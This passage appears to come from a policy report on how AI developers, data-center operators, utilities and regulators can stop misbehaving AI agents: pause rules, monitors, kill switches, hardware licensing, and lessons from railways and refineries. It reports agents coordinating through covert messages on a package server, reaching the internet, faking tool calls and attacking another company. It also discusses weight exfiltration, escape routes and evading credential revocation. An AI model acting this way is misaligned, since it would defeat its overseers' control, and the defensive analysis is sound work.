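OpenAI's technical report lists most of its reforms under the heading "Changes made", but many of the sentences there are in the future tense. In August, the monitoring, the paging and the half-hour expectation were in force. The monitoring requirement covered reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was still building software to end evaluations when nobody answered a page, and a way to halt every evaluation of a given type across the company.

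By November, OpenAI had delivered much of the software. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that monitoring now covers all internal deployments in which models use tools. Raj reports that Control Room was in use across the company's research infrastructure. Control Room accepts stop orders from monitors, so a stop no longer has to wait for a person.

OpenAI now stops the work automatically in at least one case, when its monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This is a good first automatic trigger because OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Any contact breaks the rules whatever the model intended, so nobody has to interpret its reasoning first. OpenAI says it aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe issues. That will be harder for signals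 such as deception, where a monitor has to judge what text means.

Control Room can stop only the jobs that go through it. The Insider reports that OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside the system. In November, OpenAI's standard practice for frontier research was to block all requests if Control Room failed, and it planned to extend this to other research within days. The public versions of its models run on separate infrastructure, which already had its own way to take a model down.

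The promises about people are harder to check. In August, OpenAI said it was adding a four-part protocol for misalignment to its response plan.

- *Severity-based triggers* will define which behaviors staff must escalate and how they respond at each level. OpenAI's examples are attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents, and getting around another company's security controls.
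- *An escalation protocol* will make sure that someone assesses a warning and passes it on, whether it comes from a monitor or an employee.
- *Response ownership* will specify which teams have to take part.
- *Decision rights* will settle who may pause or end the activity, isolate systems, impose containment measures, notify affected parties and approve a restart.

The second example of a trigger, unauthorized coordination, would have covered agents leaving one another messages, so the team that saw those messages in late May would have been required to pass the warning on. But the list of decision rights doesn't include electrical power or the companies that supply OpenAI's computing, so an engineer following the protocol would have to improvise if isolating the systems failed.

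OpenAI also plans separate thresholds for reinforcement learning. Depending on severity, it would contain the problem immediately, correct it while training continues, or wait until the next run to address it. Waiting needs care because the model can keep learning the behavior until the run ends, as the model behind the July breach may have done.

OpenAI was still describing this work in general terms in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) refers to "clearer rules for when to escalate concerns" and pledges that OpenAI will slow or stop systems it cannot safeguard. The pledge is welcome, but it doesn't help an engineer decide what to do about a particular alarm.

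OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders senior to the engineers, assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. These bodies are well suited to deciding whether to resume training after a pause, but no one should have to wait for them before ordering a pause.

None of the protocol's four parts includes a drill. OpenAI regularly tests the barriers around its models by having its strongest ones try to reach the internet or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. These tests don't show whether the people on call would pause a run that mattered to their colleagues.

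### Safety cases for training

The failed repair in early July showed that rules for restarting matter as much as rules for stopping. After the breach, OpenAI let research jobs resume one at a time and didn't automatically approve even its lower-risk hacking evaluations. Training of its most capable models stopped again in September, and The Insider reports that it resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet.

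On September 28, OpenAI proposed a more general rule. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation and nuclear power.

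According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can make such an argument in three main ways: by arguing that the model is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. An alarm can directly undermine the argument. If a run is considered acceptable because its agents can't reach the internet, and one of them reaches it, that argument no longer holds, even if the agent did little damage. Responders then have a reason to stop the run without having to estimate how much harm it could do.

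The proposal goes further on stopping than the August rule, which is a pause by default after half an hour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a priority alert that notifies the person on call and automatically pauses the run before it leads to harm. This is an automatic stop followed by a human check.

Other parts of the proposal would make alarms more trustworthy. OpenAI recommends keeping agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter. This would help investigators, but it wouldn't stop an agent from faking a command before the system records it. OpenAI also recommends that automated graders never see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Finally, it recommends that developers track how often a model recognizes that it is being tested, and block the model from proceeding if it exceeds set limits.

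The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not models that employees or customers are already using. Automatically pausing a model in use would interrupt people's work, and a false alarm would do more harm than during training.

By November, OpenAI had put part of the proposal into practice. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case, according to CIOL. In principle, OpenAI could respond quickly to a flaw that many jobs share by withdrawing approval from one safety case and stopping every job that depends on it. How much protection the approval gives depends on the quality of the safety case, and only six weeks earlier OpenAI had said it was still working towards full safety cases.

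### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in a rewrite that took effect in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer stops alone, less careful rivals will set the pace.

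This point has some merit, because a pause by one developer may avert very little harm if a rival builds an equally dangerous model a month later. OpenAI similarly says its own pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage, and gives this as a reason for common standards, according to Anews.

At most one developer can have a significant lead, so if every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, it could hold back only the leader. In a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners, it would hold back nobody. Stelling and colleagues had already warned in 2025 that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

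The argument from competition also applies only to capability thresholds. If a company's own agents are breaking into another firm's servers, stopping them prevents that harm whatever the company's rivals do. So Anthropic's change gives no reason to hesitate when an alarm sounds. But companies that get used to weighing competition when deciding whether to stop training could start doing the same when responding to incidents, particularly if the response would interrupt a major training run.

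After dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, according to the same press coverage of OpenAI's proposal. The company says the delay had nothing to do with any security incident. Companies can evidently pause without a rule requiring it, but nobody could have held Anthropic to this delay, and outsiders could not have predicted it from the company's policy.

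### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, made the most detailed comparison of what developers promise. In December 2025, they scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published all 780 scores, each with the passages it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

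Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion. Much of the gap is therefore not due to unsolved science.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, including safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
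| Governance, including who decides | 20% | 75% |

Governance has the widest gap and matters most once an alarm has sounded. The researchers found it unclear who has the final say or a veto over major steps such as pausing development. The median company scored zero for having an executive dedicated to risk. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned something similar. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. A company can write down who may stop a model, and who takes over when that person is unavailable, without a research breakthrough.

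Plans for a loss of control were also thin. The researchers looked for safeguards, but companies typically described open research directions instead. Most companies scored close to zero on finding risks that nobody had identified beforehand. OpenAI's agents exposed this weakness when they turned a package server into a message board.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documents may not reflect what a company does, that they measured whether a commitment is present and not how good it is, and that scoring involves judgment. They also accept that low scores may be natural in a field this young. A company could score badly because it never published its excellent night-time procedure or, more worryingly, score well on its published commitments even though its procedure is poor in practice.

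A study that reads only frameworks would miss OpenAI's half-hour rule, the most specific thing the company has said about stopping a model, because OpenAI announced it in a blog post and an incident report. The scores also predate the breach and Anthropic's rewrite. They are a fair guide to what the industry had promised by the end of 2025, but a poor one to how quickly any one company would respond today.

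### How much discretion to leave

Most of the frameworks in the study use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. Stelling and colleagues object that this wording leaves outsiders unable to predict what a company will do or to check afterwards whether it did what it promised. They also found that some commitments had become weaker between versions. Unless the company publishes its reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it made a sensible correction or just lowered its standards.

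They also grant that this flexibility may be pragmatic, and critics sometimes underrate the case for it. Developers are writing rules for models that don't exist yet. A rule written for last year's danger may force a pointless stop this year and miss the real problem. Stops are also expensive. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used just to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. A company that has set itself too strict a rule may end up quietly ignoring it.

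California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives developers a reason to keep specific commitments out of it. A company that writes "within 30 minutes" in its framework risks a fine if it misses that deadline. It can reduce that risk by writing "promptly" there and putting the 30 minutes in a blog post. If fines push the most useful commitments into less binding documents, outsiders may learn less about them.

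Discretion does the least harm when there is plenty of time. A committee with three weeks to decide whether to release a model with a borderline test score will probably do better than a formula. Someone woken by an alarm four minutes ago is in a much worse position to use good judgment, and has colleagues who would rather not lose their run. A fixed rule helps that person, and also protects them afterwards if the alarm turns out to be false.

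The first pause after an alarm should be mandatory, but a developer could reasonably keep flexible wording for releases, long pauses in training and most of what happens after an agent has stopped. OpenAI could make the first pause mandatory by changing "expected to pause" to "must pause" and naming the person who decides when teams disagree. It could then publish how often staff met the deadline and how often they let a flagged run continue, so that outsiders could check the rule without reducing investigators' discretion.

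## What data-center and cloud operators can see and switch off

The measures OpenAI has announced since August stop software, whether a job, an evaluation or a model. An engineer who has tried all of them and still sees agents moving through the network has to turn to whoever controls the accounts and the circuit breakers. In a rented data hall, that is the operator, which can stop almost anything in its building but usually can't tell when something is wrong.

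### Seven ways to stop the machines

The table lists the stopping methods from least to most disruptive. The first is a workload stop, and the last three are facility shutdowns. The times are rough, are measured from when the order is given, and assume that whoever receives the order already has the access they need.

| Means | Who can act | Time | What else goes down | How staff restore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
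| Cancel the job in the scheduler | The developer, or the operator if it runs the scheduler | Seconds to a minute | Nothing outside the job | Resubmit it from its last checkpoint |
| Revoke credentials | Whoever issued them | Seconds to minutes, or hours if old ones stay valid until they expire | Other programs that share them | Issue new ones |
| Suspend the cloud account | The cloud provider | Minutes | Everything in the account, possibly including public services and logs | Lift the suspension and restart each service |
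| Isolate the network | The developer, cloud provider or colocation operator | Seconds with prepared rules; hours if staff must first find every path | Every service that needs outside traffic | Reopen the paths one by one |
| Cut power to racks or a hall | The operator's facility staff | Seconds remotely, minutes by hand | Every job on those racks | Restart in stages, over hours |
| Emergency power-off | Staff in the room | Seconds | The whole room, often with its cooling | Inspect the equipment, then restart in stages |
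| Disconnect from the grid | The utility or grid operator | Seconds to minutes with a remote switch | Often no computing at all, at first | Reconnect with the utility's agreement |

A job scheduler is the program that assigns work to a cluster's machines. By default, Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, gives a cancelled job 30 seconds to exit and then kills it. Staff still have to know which jobs to cancel, and in July OpenAI's agents had started their own groups of programs.

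MuleSoft's kill switch blocks the credentials an agent needs for its task, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a program use other systems. The company told Axios that the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That may be true of credentials MuleSoft manages, but an agent that has stolen someone else's can keep using them until their owner notices.

Revocation is also easier if every agent has its own credentials. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises businesses to give each agent workload an identity and use the cloud platform's existing controls to limit or revoke its access. If an agent shares a key with other programs, revoking that key may also stop dozens of harmless ones.

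Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire. If they last an hour, an agent loses its access within the hour even if nobody responds to the alarm. But software often renews credentials automatically, which would defeat the purpose. The system that issues them would have to refuse renewal while an alarm about that agent is unresolved, which would pause the agent by default.

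### The British advice to keep a plug within reach

In interim advice published on August 20, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said organizations should always be able to "pull the plug" on autonomous agents and halt them immediately, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

Turner explains in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that stopping an agent's own process may not be enough, so organizations also need controls that quickly restrict its network access and interrupt its communication with the model. An agent's program often runs on one machine and the model on another. When someone cuts the link between them, the program can't decide what to do next, although it can finish any instructions it already has. The NCSC therefore recommends keeping the agents, their supporting systems and the model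 on separate infrastructure where possible, which gives responders a link to cut.

The guidance grades network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access at the bottom to no external access and a locally hosted model at the top. The top level needs no emergency isolation because there is no outside connection to cut. At lower levels, the default should be to block all connections except those on an approved list. A second scale grades how well an agent's computing is separated from other work. Its highest level is dedicated hardware, which would let an operator cut power to the agents' racks without shutting down anyone else's.

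The NCSC says organizations may want to run early experiments during office hours and extend them to nights and weekends only after the controls have proved effective. This would help the engineer on call more than any new equipment. A developer rushing to finish a training run won't like this advice but could follow it for hazardous evaluations such as ExploitGym.

The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said after the summer's incidents that "relying on detection alone after the fact" would not be enough. The guidance reflects this, but it is for organizations that build environments for agents and doesn't cover what an operator should do when a tenant calls. Formal guidance will eventually replace it.

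### Batteries and generators keep the machines running

Operators can often switch off a rack remotely through power strips that accept commands over a network. Whoever manages the servers can also turn them off through a controller built into each machine, which works even when the main processor has crashed. In a colocation center, the tenant normally manages the servers, while the operator controls the breakers.

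Many halls also have an emergency power-off button that cuts power to all the equipment in the room, including battery power, to protect firefighters from electric shock. People have pressed these buttons by accident, so many sites put covers over them.

After a sudden power cut, staff have to bring racks back in stages, replace failed parts and repair damaged files. A training run resumes from its last checkpoint, so a run that saves one every hour loses at most an hour of completed training. The rest of the loss comes from the time the hall is offline.

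Disconnecting a data center from the grid may not stop any of its computers or the AI agents running on them. Batteries between the incoming supply and the servers take over without an interruption. They typically last several minutes, and the diesel generators usually start within one minute. Sites with full backup often store enough fuel for a day or more and can order deliveries. Some large AI sites also generate much of their own electricity.

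To stop the machines after the utility cuts power, someone has to break the circuit between the batteries and the racks, or keep the generators from starting and wait for the batteries to run down. Only people at the site or with remote access to its equipment can do this. A government might want to use the utility's switch when the operator refuses to act, but the switch depends on the operator's cooperation to stop the machines.

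This happened by accident on a large scale in July 2024, when a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused a series of brief voltage dips. Data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched to their backup supplies within a couple of minutes, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid. The backup supplies carried the load, and the grid suddenly had more power than its customers were using. Frequency and voltage rose, and grid operators had to intervene to bring the voltage down.

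### What an operator sees without reading customers' data

An operator can see electrical load, temperature, and which customer pays for which machines. It can also see where network traffic goes, when, and in what volume, without reading the contents. A cloud provider has records of the commands customers give its systems, such as to create a machine or a storage area.

Tools for monitoring processors add mostly technical detail to what operators can see. NVIDIA, which makes most of the processors used for AI, offers a service called Fleet Intelligence that inventories an operator's chips, checks their health and confirms cryptographically that they are genuine and unaltered. Converge Digest reports that the service is optional and read-only, and that NVIDIA stresses it has no kill switch and can't change how a chip behaves. An operator using the service in July would have seen that its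 processors were healthy and busy.

External measurements might also show roughly what type of work a cluster is doing. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a workshop paper by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists this among the ways authorities could monitor data centers. It could expose a company secretly training a model after promising not to. But OpenAI's agents were running in an evaluation the company had approved, so their work would have looked normal even if it had been classified correctly.

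Operators are most likely to notice misbehavior in network traffic. A machine that tries thousands of addresses in a few minutes stands out even if no one reads its messages, and a scan set off OpenAI's own security alert in June. However, an operator may not see traffic that stays inside a tenant's private network, and some customers scan other machines as part of their business. An upload to an outside storage service, like the one OpenAI's agents made before their attack on Hugging Face, looks like a backup.

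A complaint from a victim is easier to act on. When Hugging Face asked Modal to lock the agents out, Hugging Face could explain exactly what they had done. But victims often don't know whom to call. The NCSC wants organizations to make their agents' activity easy to attribute, for example by using internet addresses that anyone can trace to the organization. OpenAI and Hugging Face took days to match their records, and traceable addresses could have shortened that delay. Such addresses help only while agents use their organization's network, and the July agents launched part of their attack from someone else's.

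### NVIDIA's watchdog on a separate processor

On September 28, NVIDIA introduced Sentry, a system that would let whoever runs it see much more. Sentry runs on the BlueField-4, a processor that handles a machine's network traffic and is separate from the one running the agent. NVIDIA (2026) says this means the agent can't reach Sentry's checks, even if it takes over the main machine.

In NVIDIA's reference design, the agent's only path to the model passes through this processor. Software there decrypts each request and checks it against rules about what the agent may do. A second component reads the memory of the environment where the agent runs to check whether the programs in it are approved. Specialized AI models can look for changes in behavior before a message goes through or while it does. NVIDIA says Sentry can cut off an agent that breaks a rule within milliseconds.

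Sentry also keeps records that the agent can't quietly alter. That would help responders spot faked tool calls like the ones in the July transcripts.

The milliseconds cover only enforcement, not the time needed to recognize misbehavior. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* notes that the operator's policies determine what Sentry blocks, and that it is still unclear whether the system can reliably recognize unwanted activity. In May, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a package server they were allowed to use. A rule permitting traffic to that server would have let the messages through unless one of the AI models detected something odd in them. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* reasonably calls Sentry a safety net rather than a universal off switch.

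The claim that agents can't get around the hardware also needs outside testing. NVIDIA makes the general claim that attackers "cannot tamper with or bypass" the policies its BlueField security enforces. But software complicated enough to decrypt and judge every message probably has flaws, and agents with strong hacking skills will look for them.

In a rented hall, either the operator or the developer could run Sentry. If the operator runs it, it can read its tenant's traffic, which a developer with valuable secrets may refuse to allow. If the developer runs it, the operator sees no more than it did before. As a compromise, the developer could write the rules, and the operator could receive only an alert when Sentry cuts off an agent. The operator's night manager would then have evidence from a source other than the caller, without reading the traffic.

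### What contracts permit and what they require

Cloud providers already have broad rights to suspend customers. In 2025, Amazon Web Services' standard customer agreement let the company suspend an account as soon as it gave notice if the customer's use posed a security risk to the service or to anyone else. Google Cloud's terms normally gave a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of its usage rules, but allowed immediate suspension if the activity could harm the service, other customers or Google's network.

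Under terms like these, an operator that believed an alarm about agents attacking another company could easily justify a suspension. It wouldn't lose much revenue either, because under Amazon's agreement customers still owed fees during a suspension and received no credit for the downtime. The worry about liability that Vermeer described to USA TODAY therefore applies mainly when a stop affects other customers. But large developers negotiate their own contracts, which may considerably limit the provider's rights.

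These clauses allow the operator to act but don't require it to. No developer or operator appears to have published an agreement that requires the operator to cut off a network or switch off power when the developer raises an alarm. A confidential contract could contain such a clause, but outsiders can't rely on it. The shared playbook that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023 would fill this gap.

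A weaker arrangement would be enough for the developer's own equipment. Colocation operators commonly offer "remote hands", a service in which their technicians carry out tasks for tenants, such as restarting a server. A developer that rents a whole hall could use this service to have its own racks switched off. The technician would have to verify the caller's identity and authority, but wouldn't need to judge whether the alarm was true, because the tenant is entitled to switch off its own machines for any reason.

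The operator needs to weigh the evidence only if the stop would also affect other tenants. In that case, an operator that bears the whole cost of a shutdown but only part of the loss from an incident will probably wait too long. If the developer agreed by contract to cover the operator's costs whenever it requested a stop, the operator would have little financial reason to wait. The developer would still have a reason to be careful, because it would pay for needless stops, and it has the logs to help it judge whether a stop is needed.

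Companies that buy software with AI built in face a similar uncertainty. IT Brew raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to shut the AI off. If the contract doesn't specify, each may wait for the other to act.

### Texas's switch for large electricity users

Texas has come closest to building a remote off switch for data centers, though for reasons unrelated to AI misbehavior. Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025. According to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*, the law lets the state's grid operator remotely disconnect data centers and other large users when the grid is under extreme stress, a power people soon called a "kill switch".

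The mandatory part applies to customers that draw at least 75 megawatts. Utility Dive reports that they must install shutoff equipment before they can connect, and that utilities may disconnect them during "firm load shed", when utilities cut off customers to keep the grid from failing. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the requirements cover only connections made after December 31, 2025, and exempt critical industrial and natural gas facilities. The utility and the customer are expected to coordinate their response. A separate voluntary program gives at least 24 hours' notice, which would be far too long for an AI alarm.

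Regulators have begun applying similar conditions to individual projects. In July 2026, Texas approved an AI data center next to a wind farm on condition that the facility cut its demand quickly in grid emergencies. Wilden (2026), in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, reports that the order could become an early template for other sites with their own power source.

The arrangement has much that an AI emergency plan lacks. The switch is already in place, the law names who may use it, and both sides know beforehand that it could be used. Grid control rooms also have staff at all hours. A developer's alarm could go through the same channel, since a utility is physically able to open the switch for any reason.

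But a utility would have no basis for deciding whether to act on an AI alarm. It measures the power shortages that trigger the law, but it would have to take the alarm on trust. Vermeer told USA TODAY that anyone pulling a kill switch would want to act quickly and be fairly sure it was necessary, and that this is harder for government staff than for whoever operates the model. A utility would have even less access to the evidence. The rule would also not cover many sites that are older, smaller or in another state.

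Backup power is the bigger obstacle. A data center that switches to its generators stops drawing power from the grid, just as it would if it shut down, so a system designed to relieve the grid doesn't need to check whether the computers stopped.

Other Texas rules instead aim to keep data centers connected during brief disturbances, so that they don't drop off together as they did in Virginia. The state's Public Utility Commission unanimously adopted these "ride-through" rules on July 9, 2026, to help prevent cascading outages, according to Webb (2026), in *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. A commission staff member quoted by DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*, wrote that the reliability concerns increase with each large computing site that connects.

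An emergency shutdown of a very large AI campus could disturb the grid, and shutting down several at once certainly could. The data-center operator should therefore stop the jobs first, which lowers demand within minutes, and warn the grid operator before opening the breakers. The warning adds a second call to the escalation chain, but staff can make it while the jobs are ending. Because a grid disturbance could affect people who have never used the data center, *C*, the cost of a needless stop, can include a risk to them.

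In August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the Texas grid and threatened to deny access to projects that withhold information, including who owns them (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). He ordered the audit for other reasons, but responders trying to stop an AI system at an unfamiliar site would need to know who owns the site.

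### One building and many copies

How hard it is to stop an AI depends on where its copies are running. Vermeer says that stopping AI in a single building could be trivially easy, but that a global stop might go as far as shutting down the internet. Axios is also right that there is "no single plug to pull" for powerful systems, because they run across many computers.

If every copy of a model runs under the developer's control, the developer can withdraw it everywhere through software, which is better than shutting it down site by site. If a model runs at ten sites and each local shutdown has an independent 95% chance of working, all ten would succeed only about 60% of the time. A central order can also fail, for example because the list of copies is incomplete, but it doesn't depend on staff at all ten sites responding.

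Cutting power at one site could trigger activity at another. The Indian Express (2026) notes that data centers have robust backup systems to save workloads during an outage. For a public AI service, these can include software that redirects customers' requests to another site when the first loses power. Responders therefore have to block the model or turn off the automatic transfer before they cut the power.

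Copies that other people control are much harder to shut down. Gulf News points out that a provider's power over its own service doesn't extend to versions that others run independently. A developer can withdraw its own copies of an openly released model, but this doesn't affect the rest.

The worst case is a model that copies its own weights to outside machines. How long the developer has to prevent this depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection. One terabyte of weights could be copied over a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about 13 minutes, well within the hour that OpenAI's response targets allow. If the operator limited outbound traffic to 100 megabits per second, the same transfer would take about 22 hours. Such a limit works without an alarm or a decision, but it would obstruct a developer that regularly moves checkpoints between sites, who would need a separate,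 approved route for them.

Barnett and colleagues write that if an AI system escaped, responders would first have to find out which hardware it was running on, perhaps through its internet address. If it had reached only a few data centers, shutting it down would be relatively straightforward. If it had spread to personal computers or a network of hijacked machines, tracking it could be "effectively impossible". For that case, they suggest research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, and widespread cyberattacks. They don't claim that any of these would work, and officials seem unlikely to use them unless a catastrophe had already begun.

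They also suggest slowing the spread in advance by having cloud providers, banks and online job platforms check that their customers are real people. That would make it harder for an AI system to rent machines or earn money to pay for them. Such checks are probably the most useful thing operators could do about copies, because they don't require operators to recognize misbehavior. The checks wouldn't stop an agent that breaks into an existing customer's account, as OpenAI's agents did.

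University of Florida law professor Thinh Nguyen is more pessimistic. He told USA TODAY that a harness can be just 20 or 30 lines of code, spread over several computers, and that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee stopping it. Most incidents don't require that much certainty. A harness does nothing without a model, so model providers could stop many such agents by refusing their requests, as long as the agents can't run capable models of their own.

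The Barnett paper is mainly about a coordinated halt by governments to dangerous AI work. It compares five plans, from a last-minute response after serious harm to a moratorium on making new AI chips, and rates how ready the technology for each one is. "High" means no technological hurdle remains, "medium" means real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means there are no working prototypes or important aspects are still undefined.

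| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking shipments of AI chips | High |
| Inspecting data centers and monitoring them continuously | High |
| Monitoring or restricting computing at the level of the data center | High |
| Gathering AI chips into declared data centers | Medium |
| Verifying a chip's location through its hardware | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting computing through the chip | Low |
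| Monitoring or restricting computing through software | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting consumer computers | Low |

These ratings are preliminary estimates and cover only technology, so a high rating doesn't mean that anyone has the authority or the will to act. Software gets a low rating because Barnett and colleagues have in mind governments supervising companies that might cheat, and they note that software may be easier to subvert. OpenAI can stop a research job in 35 seconds, but it is running its own system and wants it to work.

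### Chips that need renewed permission

A chip could also stop by itself unless someone keeps renewing its authorization. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips with an "operating license". According to Axios, such a chip would need valid authorization to work. Responders could then stop it by withholding the next authorization, without finding the building or persuading its owner. Backup generators wouldn't help, because the chip would stop even with power.

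The speed of this method depends on how long each license lasts. If licenses run for 30 days and expire at different times, a chip will keep working for 15 days on average after someone decides not to renew. That may be fast enough to enforce a treaty, but it is too slow to stop an attack in progress. With one-hour licenses, the average falls to half an hour, about the same as OpenAI's limit for ruling out a false alarm. But then a licensing outage of just over an hour would stop every chip that depends on the service, including those in hospitals or power companies.

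That service would also be a major target for attack. Attackers could halt computing in many countries at once by blocking renewals, or keep a dangerous system running by stealing the signing keys. OpenAI's Control Room has the same design on a smaller scale. Its jobs also stop when it fails, but a crash there interrupts only one company's research.

Axios says that versions of the technology already exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Barnett and colleagues' low rating is harsher, probably because they are judging whether a chip could resist its own owner. Redesigning chips without hurting their performance could take years, according to The Indian Express, and the chips already in data centers would keep working without a license. Countries with advanced chips would also have to agree to include the mechanism, or buyers could choose chips without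 it.

NVIDIA sells Sentry, which lets customers cut off their own agents, but it assures customers that Fleet Intelligence gives no one a kill switch over their chips. This suggests that customers will pay for a switch they hold, but that few would volunteer for one held by a supplier or a foreign government. Governments would therefore probably have to require licensed chips. Until they do, anyone who wants to stop a model in someone else's data center will still have to reach its operators.

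## How railways, process plants and nuclear reactors assign the power to stop

The person who notices that a machine is dangerous is often not the one allowed to switch it off. Older industries settled who may do so, usually after people had died. Perez traces how the law assigned this power for escalators, process plants and railways, and regulators' documents show how nuclear plants assign it.

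| System | What people see | Who may stop it | What a wrong stop costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | A fallen or trapped rider | Anyone present | Riders may fall |
| Process plant, such as a refinery | Instrument readings and alarms | Trained operators or automatic equipment | Lost production; an abrupt stop can release toxic or flammable material |
| Railway | Smoke, an obstruction or a stalled train, often visible from only one place | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers usually decide | Delays, stranded passengers, and possibly a collision |
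| Nuclear reactor | Pressure, temperature and power readings | Automatic equipment or a licensed operator | Lost electricity and an unplanned test of the safety equipment |

### The escalator button anyone may press

For more than twenty minutes in February 2026, riders at Davis station passed a man trapped on an escalator, though some tried to help. Perez notes that two people pulled at him briefly before moving on. About 12 people walked past before someone called 911 after roughly 18 minutes, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator. Any rider could have stopped it, but even the person who called 911 apparently looked for someone official to act.

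An engineer who is allowed to end a run could still make the mistake of calling a colleague first. Permission in a policy document is therefore not enough, and the alert that wakes the engineer should include the stop command. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) similarly advises riders to note where the stop buttons are as they approach the escalator.

Needless stops can also do harm on escalators, because an emergency stop takes effect at once and can throw riders off their feet, whereas an ordinary stop slows the steps gently. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing its emergency stop buttons because it feared pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them.

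A gentler stop makes it safer to let more people use the stop button. For an AI job, the nearest equivalent is to save a checkpoint before halting, which limits lost work but gives a misbehaving agent a little more time.

### Shutting down a process plant in order

A refinery holds material that is hot, under pressure or reacting. Cutting the power without regard to the material's condition can cause the explosion or leak that operators are trying to prevent, so they shut the plant down in a planned sequence. If they don't respond to an alarm, automatic equipment closes valves once a reading crosses a set limit. Relief valves and physical containment provide further protection. In a common design, losing power or a signal also moves the process toward its safe state.

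An AI site needs a planned shutdown sequence, even though cutting power to servers doesn't cause an explosion. If agents are spreading, staff should isolate the network first. If not, they can end the jobs, save the logs and turn off automatic transfers to other sites before opening the breakers. Perez points out that someone also has to cancel any tasks the halted agents had scheduled.

Following a sequence doesn't help if operators misread the alarm. At 2:51 a.m. on November 15, 2014, alarms at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, indicated high pressure. Staff blamed a common, long-standing problem with water in the pipes, but the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers. OpenAI's responders also had a familiar explanation on June 27, when they traced a network scan to an approved hacking test. Responders can easily mistake an explanation of where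 an alarm came from for evidence that it is harmless.

US federal law assigns emergency shutdowns of process plants to "qualified operators". Other workers may refuse a task they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury, but their refusal doesn't shut down the plant. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown over a safety hazard and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

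California's rule would suit an AI developer well. The OpenAI team that saw agents using a message board in late May may not have had the authority to stop the training runs, but it could have had the right to recommend a stop to a named person on duty who could order one without anyone else's approval.

### Stopping a train without endangering the next one

Stopping one train affects what the trains behind it can safely do. Before radio, railways warned the drivers behind with detonators, small explosive charges that a passing wheel sets off. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, the guard of a stalled train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box sooner, and lay detonators along the way. A driver who heard one had to stop and could then proceed cautiously. He had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

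Developers could apply this rule to their monitors. If a monitor stops reporting, the agents it watches should pause until it returns. OpenAI's Control Room already blocks requests when it fails, but Anthropic's service kept running for some users while its biological-weapons filters were off for them for eleven months.

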